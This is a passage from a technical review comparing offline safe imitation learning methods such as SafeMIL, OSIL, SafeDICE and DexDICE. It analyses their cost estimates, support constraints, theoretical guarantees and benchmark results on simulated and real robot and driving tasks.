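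More simply, a designer using SafeMIL could have people judge which trajectories in a sample from the archive exceed the real limit, then set the threshold on the learned total where it best separates those trajectories from the rest. That would calibrate the threshold for recorded driving, but not for new behaviour by the learned policy.

### Costs of actions nobody recorded

A cost critic can also make unsafe actions look safe. Wu and colleagues explain that even if the critic's errors average zero, a policy trained to minimise estimated cost will favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 20, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate is 12.3 on average. With a limit of 15, the policy would look safe even though every action breaks the limit.

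The error then spreads because the critic's training target for the current state includes its estimate for the next one, Q(s′, π(s′)). OSIL trains Q on recorded steps, but π may choose an action that no driver took in s′. In online learning, trying the action would reveal its true cost. An offline learner can't try it, and the problem is worst for actions that nobody recorded. For leaving the road, both the critic and the cost model would have to extrapolate.

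Wu and colleagues add that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be accurate enough to compare with a limit. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. OSIL never compares Q with a limit, so it avoids that failure, but errors in the ranking could still draw the policy towards an unrecorded action that only appears to have a low cost.

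The cloning term limits this by pulling the policy back towards recorded actions. Suppose that drivers on a certain road average 50 km/h, and the policy's speed follows a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 5. The critic wrongly predicts that each extra km/h lowers the long-run cost by 2. The policy's average speed then rises by

λ × 2 × 5² = 50λ km/h

With λ = 0.01 the error adds 0.5 km/h, but with λ = 0.1 it adds 5 km/h. Raising λ to make the policy safer also increases the effect of the critic's errors.

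Staying close to the data has limited benefit when the data is unsafe. Guo and colleagues prove that a policy close to the data-collecting policy can't have a much higher cost, but in the driving example the data-collecting policy crosses red lights in a quarter of its steps. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1, guaranteeing an extra discounted cost of no more than 5 would require a KL divergence of about one eight-millionth, even under favourable assumptions. The cloning term also acts only in recorded states, so if the policy drifts into new ones, nothing keeps its actions sensible.

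Most remedies in offline safe reinforcement learning deliberately overestimate cost. Wu and colleagues train several critics and estimate cost as their average plus a multiple of their disagreement, which tends to be larger where data is scarce. Guo and colleagues do the same offline. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost estimates for unsafe and unrecorded actions. Overestimating cost sacrifices some return because the policy also avoids good actions whose cost is merely uncertain.

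OSIL could adopt the group of critics without new labels. The method of Xu, Zhan and Zhu would be harder to adopt. It raises the estimated cost of unrecorded actions above the limit (they aim for 1.5 times the limit), so it needs a limit in the same units as the critic, which a learned cost doesn't provide.

Avoiding every unrecorded action can be a mistake too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) trains its safety critic without using unrecorded actions, but lets its recovery policy consider them, because if every recorded action in a state is dangerous, an unknown action that might be safe is the better choice. In such a state, OSIL's cloning term instead pushes the policy towards the dangerous recorded actions.

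## What changes when safe demonstrations are available?

SafeMIL and OSIL can learn which of two trajectories has a higher cost, but their data doesn't show how much cost is acceptable. A few demonstrations known to be safe would provide a reference point. Just cloning them is rarely enough, because careful demonstrators are often slow and a handful of recordings covers few situations.

DexDICE, which Seo and colleagues published in November 2026, combines three datasets. The demonstrations in the safe set follow the safety rules but may be slow. Those in the fast set earn a high return but may break the rules. The unlabelled set is much larger, contains both kinds of behaviour, and shows how actions lead from one state to another. The learner receives no rewards or costs.

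Seo and colleagues argue that it is easier to collect safe demonstrations and fast demonstrations separately than to find experts who are both safe and fast. A robot arm, for example, may move quickly when its workspace is empty and slowly when a person is near. Separate sets also help when the rules change. If a city lowers its speed limits, somebody has to relabel or replace the safe recordings, but the fast ones are still usable.

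### Matching safe drivers or staying within what they do

Suppose careful drivers crawl in 80 per cent of their steps, drive at normal speed in 20 per cent, and never cross a red light. Fast drivers crawl in 5 per cent of theirs, drive at normal speed in 65 per cent, and cross red lights in 30 per cent. The best policy would drive at normal speed most of the time, but neither group's overall behaviour is worth copying.

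Write dS for the safe distribution and dF for the fast one. One approach is to stay close to both, by minimising

KL(d‖dF) + α KL(d‖dS)

where α is now the weight on matching the safe drivers. This adapts the objective that Kim, Seo and colleagues introduced in *DemoDICE* (2022). Their problem was that a few expert demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible states and actions, which makes learning from them alone unstable. DemoDICE therefore matches the expert while also staying close to a larger, imperfect dataset.

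DexDICE replaces the second term with a constraint:

minimise KL(d‖dF)  subject to  d(s, a) = 0 wherever dS(s, a) = 0

The Bellman flow constraint applies as well. The policy has to stay inside the support of the safe data, which is the set of state-action pairs with a probability above zero in that data. The car may therefore take only actions that the safe drivers took in the same state, but it may take them more or less often than they did.

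The table compares the two approaches, ignoring the flow constraint. It assumes that the learner makes a small error and estimates that the careful drivers cross red lights in 0.1 per cent of their steps.

| Policy | Crawling | Normal speed | Red light crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match both, α = 0.1 | 7.8% | 70.6% | 21.6% |
| Match both, α = 1 | 34.6% | 62.4% | 3.0% |
| Match both, α = 10 | 73.5% | 26.3% | 0.2% |
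| Stay inside the safe support | 7.1% | 92.9% | 0% |

A small α leaves many red-light crossings, and a large α makes the car crawl. The misjudgement matters a lot because, if the learner knew that the true share was exactly zero, KL(d‖dS) would be infinite for any policy that crossed a red light, and even a tiny α would give almost the same answer as the support constraint. In practice, DexDICE's advantage comes from treating a very low estimate as zero.

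Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches in an 11 × 11 gridworld, where they could compute every distribution exactly. They varied how well the safe demonstrator performed and how safe the fast one was. The support constraint gave a high return and a low cost throughout. Matching the safe distribution reduced the return when the safe demonstrator performed badly.

They describe DexDICE as, to their knowledge, the first DICE method for offline imitation with an explicit support constraint. A close precedent is RelaxDICE. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) argued that exact matching can be overly conservative when the archive is poor, so RelaxDICE regularises the support with a relaxed divergence instead. The newer element in DexDICE is that the support comes from demonstrations chosen for their safety.

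### How DexDICE trains

The training follows SafeDICE's derivation, with a multiplier ν(s) for the flow constraint in each state. A second multiplier, λ, enforces the support constraint, and the quantity that determines each step's weight becomes

A(s, a) = log( dF / dU ) + λ 1S(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

where 1S is 1 inside the safe support and 0 outside. The weight is again exp(A − 1), so a step inside the support gets e^λ times the weight that it would have outside. Training minimises

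(1 − γ) E over p₀ [ ν(s) ] + E over dU [ exp(A(s, a) − 1) ] − λ

over both ν and λ, then clones the unlabelled set with these weights.

No finite λ removes all unsafe steps, because an exponential is never zero. With λ = 5, the starting value in the robot experiment below, the weight outside the support falls by a factor of 148. About 0.3 per cent of the car's steps would still be red-light crossings. Training keeps raising λ as long as any weight remains outside the support.

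DexDICE estimates the support by training a discriminator to tell the safe set from the unlabelled set, which gives the ratio dS/dU. It then sets a threshold at the κ-quantile of the safe demonstrations' scores, so with κ = 0.01 it rejects at most the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of safe steps. An unlabelled step counts as safe if it scores at or above the threshold.

The ratio dS/dU ranks steps in the same order as the ratio of safe to unsafe behaviour, whatever the unsafe share is, so the share doesn't have to be estimated. The safe demonstrations also fix the zero point, which is not fixed in preference learning.

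Setting κ too high removes useful behaviour first. If half the archive comes from careful drivers and half from fast ones, the ratio dS/dU is 1.88 for crawling, 0.47 for normal speed and 0 for crossing a red light. Normal speed makes up 20 per cent of the safe data, so any κ above 0.2 would exclude it and leave only crawling. In a test on one task, DexDICE's results were stable over much of the range of κ but worsened at high values.

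### What the theorem guarantees

Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal policy never takes an unsafe step. Here "unsafe" means anything in the archive that lies outside the support of the safe data. The proof has a simple core:

1. Safe demonstrators never take an unsafe step, so a perfect discriminator gives each of these steps a score of exactly zero.
2. If the trained discriminator's error is at most ε everywhere, no unsafe step scores above ε.
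3. A threshold above ε therefore excludes every unsafe step.
4. If κ is large enough, the threshold is above ε.

The last step needs

κ > κ₀ + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, n is the number of safe state-action pairs, and κ₀ is the share of safe behaviour to which even a perfect discriminator would give a low score. Apart from such borderline cases, safe steps must score more than 2ε. The proof also assumes that the n pairs are independent and that the policy stays within the archive.

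The main experiments do not meet these conditions. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than 18,444 independent safe pairs even if κ₀ is zero. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps contain only 10,000 pairs, and neighbouring steps are far from independent.

The discriminators are also too weak for a threshold to exclude every unsafe step while losing at most 1 per cent of safe ones. That would require safe steps to score above unsafe ones at least 99 per cent of the time, but Seo and colleagues measured 64 to 95 per cent across 11 tasks. The test may be too pessimistic if it counts every step of an unsafe trajectory as unsafe.

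DexDICE also assumes that every step in the safe set is safe. In the benchmark, a "safe" trajectory can have a total cost of up to 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so it can contain many unsafe steps. Suppose that the careful drivers cross red lights in 2 per cent of their steps and crawl in 78 per cent. Crossing is then inside their support, so DexDICE with κ = 0.01 does not exclude it, and the ideal policy copies the fast drivers exactly, with 30 per cent red-light crossings. Matching both distributions with α = 1 would leave about 12 per cent, so the support constraint does worse here. Raising κ to 0.05 would exclude the crossings again.

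DexDICE's support constraint only restricts which steps are possible, whereas a cost limit of 25 restricts how often unsafe steps occur. The constraint corresponds to a cost limit of zero, and the designer can't adjust it to match a limit of 25.

### From the ideal policy to a real one

The theorem covers a policy that takes only actions inside the estimated support. Weighted cloning produces a Gaussian policy, which can't exclude any action, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The policy's average action can also be wrong. For example, if half the safe drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on driving straight into the obstacle.

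Seo and colleagues measured how often the policy's actions fell outside the estimated support on six tasks. The average was 14.88 per cent, with a range from 3 per cent to 38 per cent. They then added a filter that corrects each action before the robot carries it out. The filter repeatedly adjusts the action in the direction that most increases the discriminator's score, and stops when the score reaches the threshold or the filter reaches its step limit.

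The filter reduced the share of actions outside the support to 0.88 per cent. Average return fell slightly, from 0.650 to 0.623 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average cost fell from 0.450 to 0.357 of the limit. The filter cannot restore the guarantee, because some states may have no action inside the support, and the search can miss such an action even when there is one.

Actions outside the estimated support fell by 94 per cent but cost fell by only about a fifth, so the estimate is a rough guide to what is dangerous. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the filter reduced such actions from 38 per cent to almost none, but cost barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.25 of the limit. Most of the actions it corrected there were probably harmless.

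### Results on 38 tasks

For the main test, Seo and colleagues relabelled DSRL, a benchmark of simulated robot and driving tasks. They labelled a trajectory safe if its total cost was below the task's limit, and fast if its return exceeded that of 90 per cent of safe trajectories. They gave each method 10 safe trajectories, 10 fast ones and the whole unlabelled dataset. They set κ to 0.01 on every task and tested each policy in 50 episodes, with five training runs per task.

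DexDICE kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. On 19 tasks it had the highest return of any method that kept to the limit, counting near-ties. SafeDICE, which learns from unsafe examples instead, kept to the limit on 18 tasks in a separate comparison.

The closest competitor was DemoDICE-S, which matches both distributions with α = 0.1 and clones the safe set instead of the archive:

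| | DexDICE | DemoDICE-S |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the limit | 31 of 38 | 32 of 38 |
| Best method within the limit | 19 tasks | 9 tasks |
| Average return, Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Average return, Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Average return, MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If safety strictly comes first and return only breaks ties, DemoDICE-S wins by one task. That is a small margin for five training runs, and several results were close to the limit. A cost limit implies a different rule, under which the higher return wins once both policies comply. By that rule, DexDICE wins on 27 tasks and DemoDICE-S on 6, based on the published averages. They tie on two, and both break the limit on the other three.

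The choice of κ accounts for most of DexDICE's failures. With the best of six values for each task, DexDICE would have stayed within the limit on 36 tasks. But Seo and colleagues needed trial runs to find those values.

DexDICE's results did not depend much on the cost threshold used to separate safe from unsafe trajectories. On six tasks, the threshold was varied from half the real limit to one and a half times the limit, and every average cost stayed within the real limit. This is reassuring for a designer with imperfect labels. It also suggests that DexDICE's success does not depend on the theorem's assumption that every safe step is harmless.

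### A test on a real robot

Seo and colleagues also trained DexDICE to drive a four-wheeled robot past two obstacles to a goal. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, 10 of them deliberately fast and 10 deliberately cautious. A step counted as a violation if the robot's sensor detected an obstacle within 0.65 metres, roughly the robot's own radius.

| Method | Trials that reached the goal | Time to goal | Steps in violation |
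|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Cloning fast runs, filtered by the estimated support | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE-U, which clones the whole archive with weights | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| FISOR-IL, with an estimated cost | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

DexDICE took less than half as long as the clone of the cautious runs and had no violations, though ten trials in one arena can't rule out occasional failures. The clone copied only cautious driving but still had violations for coming too close to obstacles, probably because its errors compounded. The archive gives DexDICE more recorded situations to learn from.

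Before using the robot, Seo and colleagues did trial runs of the policies in a simulator they had calibrated to it. They also used κ = 0.2 instead of 0.01.

### When the two sets are too small or too different

On six simulated tasks, DexDICE performed poorly with only two safe demonstrations because it could not reliably estimate the safe support. With 6 to 20, it stayed within the limit on average and had a higher return than the other methods that stayed within it.

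It also needs the safe and fast sets to share enough steps for a policy to get from start to finish, though the fast drivers do not have to complete any journey safely. If the sets share no steps, KL(d‖dF) is infinite for every policy inside the safe support, so the objective cannot distinguish between those policies. In the experiments, DexDICE remained safe as the fast set became more dangerous, except in the most extreme case, where only 5 per cent of the fast demonstrations were also safe.

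A designer can easily count the demonstrations, but the overlap is harder to check. Two drivers may both pass through a junction at 30 km/h without being in exactly the same state, so whether their states count as overlapping depends on how the discriminator generalises.

### Inferring the rule itself

Unlike DexDICE, inverse constraint learning is meant to infer why the safe demonstrators behave as they do. It assumes an expert who pursues a known reward while obeying an unknown rule. When the expert passes up a higher reward, the rule probably forbids whatever would have earned it.

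Most methods alternate between finding the best policy under their current guess at the safety rule and raising the cost of anything that policy does but the expert doesn't. Finding the policy normally requires trial and error, which may include the unsafe behaviour the rule is meant to prevent.

Safe demonstrations can also be consistent with more than one safety rule. Suppose a delivery driver takes a 20-minute main road instead of a 12-minute short cut past a school or a 35-minute mountain road. A rule against the short cut would explain this choice. So would a rule against both alternatives, because the driver had no reason to take the slower mountain road anyway. A rule against every route except the main road would also fit.

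The usual solution is to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that finding this set exactly is intractable, so researchers use approximations. The smallest set is also risky for a designer who puts safety first. If the main road closes, a policy that learned only to avoid the school would take the mountain road, even if the driver knew it was dangerous.

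The methods in this section need different information:

| Method | Demonstrations | Recorded reward | Trial runs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | Safe, fast and unlabelled | No | No |
| ICSDICE | Safe expert, plus recordings that may be unsafe | Yes | No |
| CF-KKT | Safe expert only | Yes, in the main version | No |
| SafeQIL | Safe expert only | Yes | Yes |

The main offline example is ICSDICE, which Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) proposed in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* for cases where collecting data is dangerous or expensive. It uses the archive to estimate the distribution of a "superior" policy, one that gets more reward than the expert. Steps that this policy takes more often than the expert does are likely to be forbidden. The method also favours constraints that forbid few things, so that they transfer better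 to other settings.

This reasoning requires an expert who earns as much reward as the rule permits. The careful drivers in the earlier example earn less than that, and the method can't tell whether they are obeying a rule or are merely slow. If the fast drivers represent the superior distribution, the method correctly treats red-light crossings as forbidden. But it also treats normal speed as forbidden, because normal speed makes up 65 per cent of the fast drivers' steps and only 20 per cent of the careful drivers'.

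When Seo and colleagues tested ICSDICE with true rewards and safe demonstrations, it exceeded the cost limit on 22 of 38 tasks. Slow experts don't explain these violations, because they should make the inferred rule too strict rather than too loose.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) object that ICSDICE still needs recordings from policies that may break the rule. Their method, CF-KKT, uses only expert demonstrations. It uses them to learn how actions change the state, then looks for small changes to the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward. The expert would have made such a change if it were allowed, so the method treats the changed behaviour as forbidden, which gives it unsafe examples without anyone having to act unsafely.

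CF-KKT combines these examples with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum under constraints. Under one of these conditions, a constraint can have a positive multiplier only where the solution lies on that constraint's boundary. A driver who holds exactly 50 km/h on an empty road, when driving faster would save time, is probably at a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues report that CF-KKT learns safer policies than existing offline methods on simulated robots, with less data. But like ICSDICE, it assumes that the expert does as well as the rule allows, at least compared with similar behaviour, so slow demonstrations would mislead it too.

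SafeQIL, by Papadopoulos and Vouros, does not infer a rule. They object to earlier methods that multiply the estimated safety of every step in a trajectory. Such methods can rate a whole trajectory unsafe because of one doubtful step, or because it has many steps that are each almost certainly safe. For example, if each of 1,000 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004.

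SafeQIL instead learns the long-run value of each action. In states that resemble the demonstrations, the agent receives the task's reward. In unfamiliar states it receives a penalty, and training discourages it from valuing any action there above an action in a similar demonstrated state. An agent that has left familiar states can therefore still gain by returning to them, which ordinary cloning rarely teaches. But the agent learns this by trial and error with observed rewards, so SafeQIL does not solve the offline problem.

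SafeQIL can perform poorly even when it learns from safe demonstrations. For each of four simulated tasks, people recorded 40 runs by keyboard, all with zero cost. SafeQIL's average costs were 34, 29, 70 and 57. These were far below an unconstrained agent's costs on three of the tasks, but all four would exceed a limit of 25. On the two hardest tasks, SafeQIL's average return was also negative, whereas the people had earned a positive return without any violations.

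## Do the methods keep to the cost limit, and what return do they give up?

The methods usually have a lower average cost than plain cloning, but few experiments show whether a policy meets a stated limit. Jang and colleagues count violations in their tests of SafeDICE but don't give the limit. In their tests of SafeMIL and OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues report costs only relative to a reference policy. Seo and colleagues use a numerical limit, which SafeDICE exceeds on more than half of their tasks.

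### SafeDICE's original tests

For Walker, Cartpole and Quadruped (a four-legged robot with a limit on joint speed), Jang and colleagues trained one policy on reward alone and another on reward minus a penalty for cost, then recorded both. For Goal and Button, two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with and without a cost constraint. (They write that the constrained policy supplied the non-preferred demonstrations for these two tasks. This must be a slip, because their dataset table gives those demonstrations nearly eight times the cost of the preferred ones on Goal.)

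For comparison, they also ran COptiDICE, an offline safe reinforcement learning method that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022. It optimises the stationary distribution much as SafeDICE does, but it learns from the true reward and cost of every step.

| Task | Violation ratio: cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE | Return: cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
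| Cartpole | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 100.2 | 99.9 | 108.0 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 100.2 | 99.7 | 87.4 |
| Goal | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Button | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 94.1 |

SafeDICE had the lowest violation ratio of the five imitation methods on every task. It almost never broke the limit on Walker, but on the other four tasks it broke it in 21 to 34 per cent of episodes, which would be hard to accept in a car or a surgical robot.

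Average costs show the same split. On Walker, the average cost was 152 for cloning, 69 for SafeDICE and 56 for the preferred demonstrations, which SafeDICE tries to imitate. SafeDICE therefore closed 87 per cent of the gap between cloning and those demonstrations. On the other four tasks it closed only 26 to 37 per cent.

The Walker limit also seems to have been loose. The worst tenth of SafeDICE's episodes had an average cost of 125, yet almost none counted as violations, so the limit was probably above 125. That is more than twice the average cost of the preferred demonstrations.

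On Cartpole, SafeDICE's worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 404, no lower than the clone's 393. Jang and colleagues explain that some violations are unavoidable because the cart starts at a random position. But COptiDICE averaged 184 in its worst tenth and broke the limit in only 6 per cent of episodes. If COptiDICE faced the same random starts, most of SafeDICE's violations were avoidable.

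Safety required giving up almost no return on four of these tasks because of how the data was made. The preferred and non-preferred demonstrations have average returns of 516 and 520 on Cartpole, 991 and 990 on Quadruped, and 19.9 and 20.0 on Goal, and the two Walker averages are also nearly equal. A learner can therefore replace unsafe behaviour with safe behaviour without losing return, so these tasks don't test how well a method handles a conflict between cost and return.

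Return and safety do conflict in Button, where the safe demonstrations have less than half the return of the unsafe ones. SafeDICE's return fell by about a fifth there, which Jang and colleagues call desirable. That is reasonable if the cost limit comes first, but even with the lower return, the policy broke the limit in 30 per cent of episodes.

### SafeMIL's results

For SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues took DSRL trajectories that passed a 50 per cent threshold for total reward. They labelled the quarter with the highest costs non-preferred and the quarter with the lowest costs preferred, and left out the rest. The table gives each method's cost as a difference from COptiDICE's, then its return on a scale where a random policy is 0 and COptiDICE is 1. The second column compares the average returns of the two groups of demonstrations.

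| Task | Preferred return as a share of non-preferred | Cloning | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 85% | 14.7, 0.97 | 9.3, 0.96 | 6.9, 0.97 | 1.2, 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 61% | 89.8, 0.87 | 60.4, 0.80 | 142.6, 0.88 | 10.2, 0.87 |
| Ant | 65% | 38.5, 1.00 | 25.7, 0.99 | 41.0, 1.01 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Point-Circle2 | 78% | 83.4, 1.08 | 4.8, 0.88 | 65.4, 1.04 | 39.2, 0.94 |
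| Point-Goal1 | 99% | 10.3, 1.70 | 11.0, 1.59 | 11.1, 1.75 | 5.6, 1.46 |
| Point-Button1 | 92% | −10.7, 1.02 | −15.1, 0.90 | −11.1, 1.08 | −10.3, 0.95 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks. The improvement was largest on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. The average cost of the worst fifth of SafeMIL's episodes there was 5 above the reference, compared with 128 above for cloning.

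SafeMIL did less well on the other two tasks. On Point-Circle2, its cost was 39 above the reference, while that of T-REX-WBC, the preference-learning baseline, was only 5 above. On Point-Button1, SafeMIL had the highest average cost of all the methods, although the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The worst fifth of its episodes also had the highest cost, at 97 above the reference.

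Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than the best baseline's. This number is misleading because it is a ratio of differences from the reference policy's cost. On Walker, for example, SafeMIL's cost is 1.2 above the reference and SafeDICE's is 6.9 above, which looks like a nearly sixfold improvement. If the reference policy's cost is 20, the actual costs are 21.2 and 26.9, and SafeDICE's is only 27 per cent higher. On Point-Button1 the differences are negative, so their ratio has no useful meaning.

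### How much return does safety require?

SafeMIL didn't consistently give up more return on tasks where safe demonstrations earn much less than unsafe ones. On Swimmer, the safe demonstrations earn only 61 per cent as much as the unsafe ones, but SafeMIL matched the clone's return at a far lower cost. On Point-Goal1, the safe and unsafe demonstrations earn almost the same, yet SafeMIL's return was 14 per cent below the clone's. Safe behaviour could earn nearly the full return there, so the loss probably came from the method.

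Group averages can also overstate how much return is lost by staying safe. In the Ant data, the preferred demonstrations have an average return of 1,865 and the non-preferred ones 2,865, which suggests a loss of about a third. SafeMIL's return was only 5 per cent lower than cloning's. One likely reason is that some safe trajectories have nearly as high a return as the unsafe ones, as statistics from Seo and colleagues show. They call a trajectory fast if its return is above a threshold that only the best tenth of safe trajectories exceed. The table starts from that threshold, and its last column gives the share of fast trajectories that are safe.

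| DSRL task | Return exceeded by a tenth of safe trajectories | Highest return in the dataset | Safe share above that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 566 | 575 | 52% |
| Ant | 2,744 | 2,976 | 10% |
| Swimmer | 158 | 239 | 15% |
| Point-Circle1 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 3% |
| AntCircle | 226 | 461 | 5% |
| BallRun | 556 | 1,327 | 7% |

On CarRun, a good learner could keep to the limit and give up almost no return. On BallRun, nine in ten safe trajectories earn less than 42 per cent of the highest return, so an imitator that meets the limit will probably give up most of the return that the fastest policies earn. Ant lies between the two. A learner that copied its best safe trajectories would give up less than 8 per cent of the highest return, but it has to find them among nine times as many unsafe trajectories with similar returns.

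The unsafe share of the DSRL datasets also varies widely, from 13 per cent on one driving task to 81 per cent on Point-Circle1. A method's average over many tasks therefore mixes cases where safety requires giving up almost no return with cases where it requires giving up a lot. Designers can learn more from the results on datasets like their own than from the average.

### SafeDICE in later tests

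SafeDICE did much worse in the SafeMIL experiments than in its original tests. Its average cost was higher than the clone's on three of the six tasks. The largest difference was on Swimmer, where SafeDICE averaged 142.6 and the clone 89.8, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

The intermediate costs that Burnwal and colleagues blame in *OSIL* can't be the whole explanation, because the archives in the SafeMIL experiments contained only the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the data. This is the two-group mixture that SafeDICE assumes.

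The settings may matter more. Burnwal and colleagues gave SafeDICE 200 unlabelled trajectories, while Jang and colleagues gave it at least 2,000. Burnwal and colleagues also used a learning rate thirty times lower and drew about 128 million recorded steps during training, compared with 614 million for the original control tasks, so the policy may not have finished learning.

The much stronger gradient penalty on the discriminator is another possible cause, because it pushes the scores of different steps closer together. Suppose the estimated ratio dU/dN lies between 0.95 and 1.05 for every step. SafeDICE then sets α̂ to 0.95, and its weights range from 0 to 1.9 before the flow constraint adjusts them. Tiny differences between scores, which may be mostly noise, would determine which steps the policy copies. This could make SafeDICE worse than cloning, which treats all steps equally.

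Both later papers omit the term −ν(s) from SafeDICE's quantity A, though the original derivation includes it. Burnwal and colleagues ran the original SafeDICE code for the OSIL experiments, so the omission in that paper is probably a misprint. They don't state which code they used for the SafeMIL experiments.

The Goal and Button tasks allow a fairly direct comparison between the original SafeDICE tests and the SafeMIL experiments. In the original tests, SafeDICE's average cost was 23 per cent below the clone's on Goal and 28 per cent below on Button. In the SafeMIL experiments, the two methods' costs differed by less than 1 on the corresponding tasks, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1. SafeDICE's original advantage therefore seems to depend on the data, the settings or both.

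### OSIL's results

For OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues used a more realistic archive that includes every DSRL trajectory that passed the 50 per cent threshold for total reward, whatever its cost. They drew the 50 labelled trajectories at random from those that were also in the top 30 per cent by cost.

The reference policy is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. CDT is a sequence model that predicts actions from past behaviour, a target return and a target cost. Like COptiDICE, it learns from true rewards and costs.

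Burnwal and colleagues present the per-task results as learning curves:

- On Walker, most of the baselines also learned low-cost policies, so OSIL's advantage was small.
- On Swimmer and Ant, OSIL learned safer policies than the baselines and kept its return.
- On Point-Circle2, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, OSIL was again safer than the baselines.

Across the six tasks, preference learning was safer than cloning and SafeDICE but less safe than OSIL. Burnwal and colleagues describe OSIL as nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline. That ratio has the same problem as SafeMIL's, because zero on the cost scale marks CDT's cost rather than no cost.

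Safety and return conflict in OSIL's data. The labelled unsafe trajectories have a higher average return than the archive on all six tasks, with the difference ranging from 9 per cent on Point-Circle2 to 43 per cent on Walker. The Walker data needs checking because the unsafe trajectories have an average return of 4,007, but Seo and colleagues list 3,418 as the highest return of any trajectory for that task. Either the two groups used different versions of the data or one of the numbers is wrong.

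The OSIL experiments don't include SafeMIL as a baseline. The two methods use different archives, labels and reference policies, so their published scores can't show which is safer.

### Thirty-eight tasks with a stated limit

Seo and colleagues ran SafeDICE and several cost-labelled methods on all 38 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 20, 40 or 80 depending on the task. The cost-labelled methods included COptiDICE, CDT, TraC and FISOR. TraC learns by sorting whole trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones, and FISOR aims for no violations wherever that is possible. FISOR-IL is an imitation version of FISOR that uses costs but no rewards.

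| Method | True labels in training | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | None, only examples of unsafe trajectories | 18 |
| COptiDICE | Reward and cost | 19 |
| CDT | Reward and cost | 20 |
| TraC | Reward and cost | 30 |
| FISOR | Reward and cost | 34 |
| FISOR-IL | Cost | 35 |

SafeDICE did almost as well as COptiDICE and CDT, even though it had far less information. Having the true costs is not enough to make a policy safe. But FISOR met the limit on 34 tasks, which shows that the datasets usually contain enough information to do so, so SafeDICE's 20 failures are not all due to the data.

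Seo and colleagues attribute these failures to unsafe examples that don't cover all the unsafe behaviour in the archive. Their labels may have made the problem harder. They counted every trajectory above the cost limit as non-preferred, whatever its return. SafeDICE's original tests instead used unsafe demonstrations from policies trained for high return. In one box-pushing task, only 7 per cent of the non-preferred trajectories passed the threshold for a high return. As the earlier OSIL test with low-return labels showed, a learner may learn little about cost from a few examples of so many kinds of failure.

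The number of tasks within the limit ignores return, so it can favour a policy that hardly does anything. This table gives the return, from about 0 to 1, followed by the cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Task | COptiDICE | CDT | FISOR | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Goal1 | 0.43, 0.60 | 0.71, 1.44 | 0.12, 0.01 | 0.36, 0.46 |
| Car-Circle1 | 0.71, 2.43 | 0.74, 1.94 | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.71, 2.33 |
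| Point-Circle2 | 0.72, 2.31 | 0.64, 0.93 | 0.74, 2.23 | 0.72, 2.48 |
| Point-Goal1 | 0.66, 0.88 | 0.74, 1.23 | 0.55, 1.06 | 0.65, 0.97 |
| Point-Button1 | 0.13, 0.92 | 0.59, 2.77 | 0.06, 0.42 | 0.11, 1.04 |
| Swimmer | 0.36, 2.95 | 0.69, 0.88 | −0.05, 1.34 | 0.38, 2.80 |

On Car-Goal1, FISOR used 1 per cent of the permitted cost but earned only a third of SafeDICE's return. SafeDICE also met the limit, so a designer who ranks policies by a cost limit should prefer it. On Car-Circle1, FISOR was the only one of the four methods that met the limit, so a designer who puts safety first would have to accept its return, which was about 30 per cent lower than the others'.

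COptiDICE and SafeDICE have very similar results on all six tasks. Both methods penalise a policy for moving away from the archive's distribution, and this penalty may affect their results more than the cost information they are given. Seo and colleagues cite a similar finding from the DSRL paper, that such penalties make a policy's safety fragile when the data is poor.

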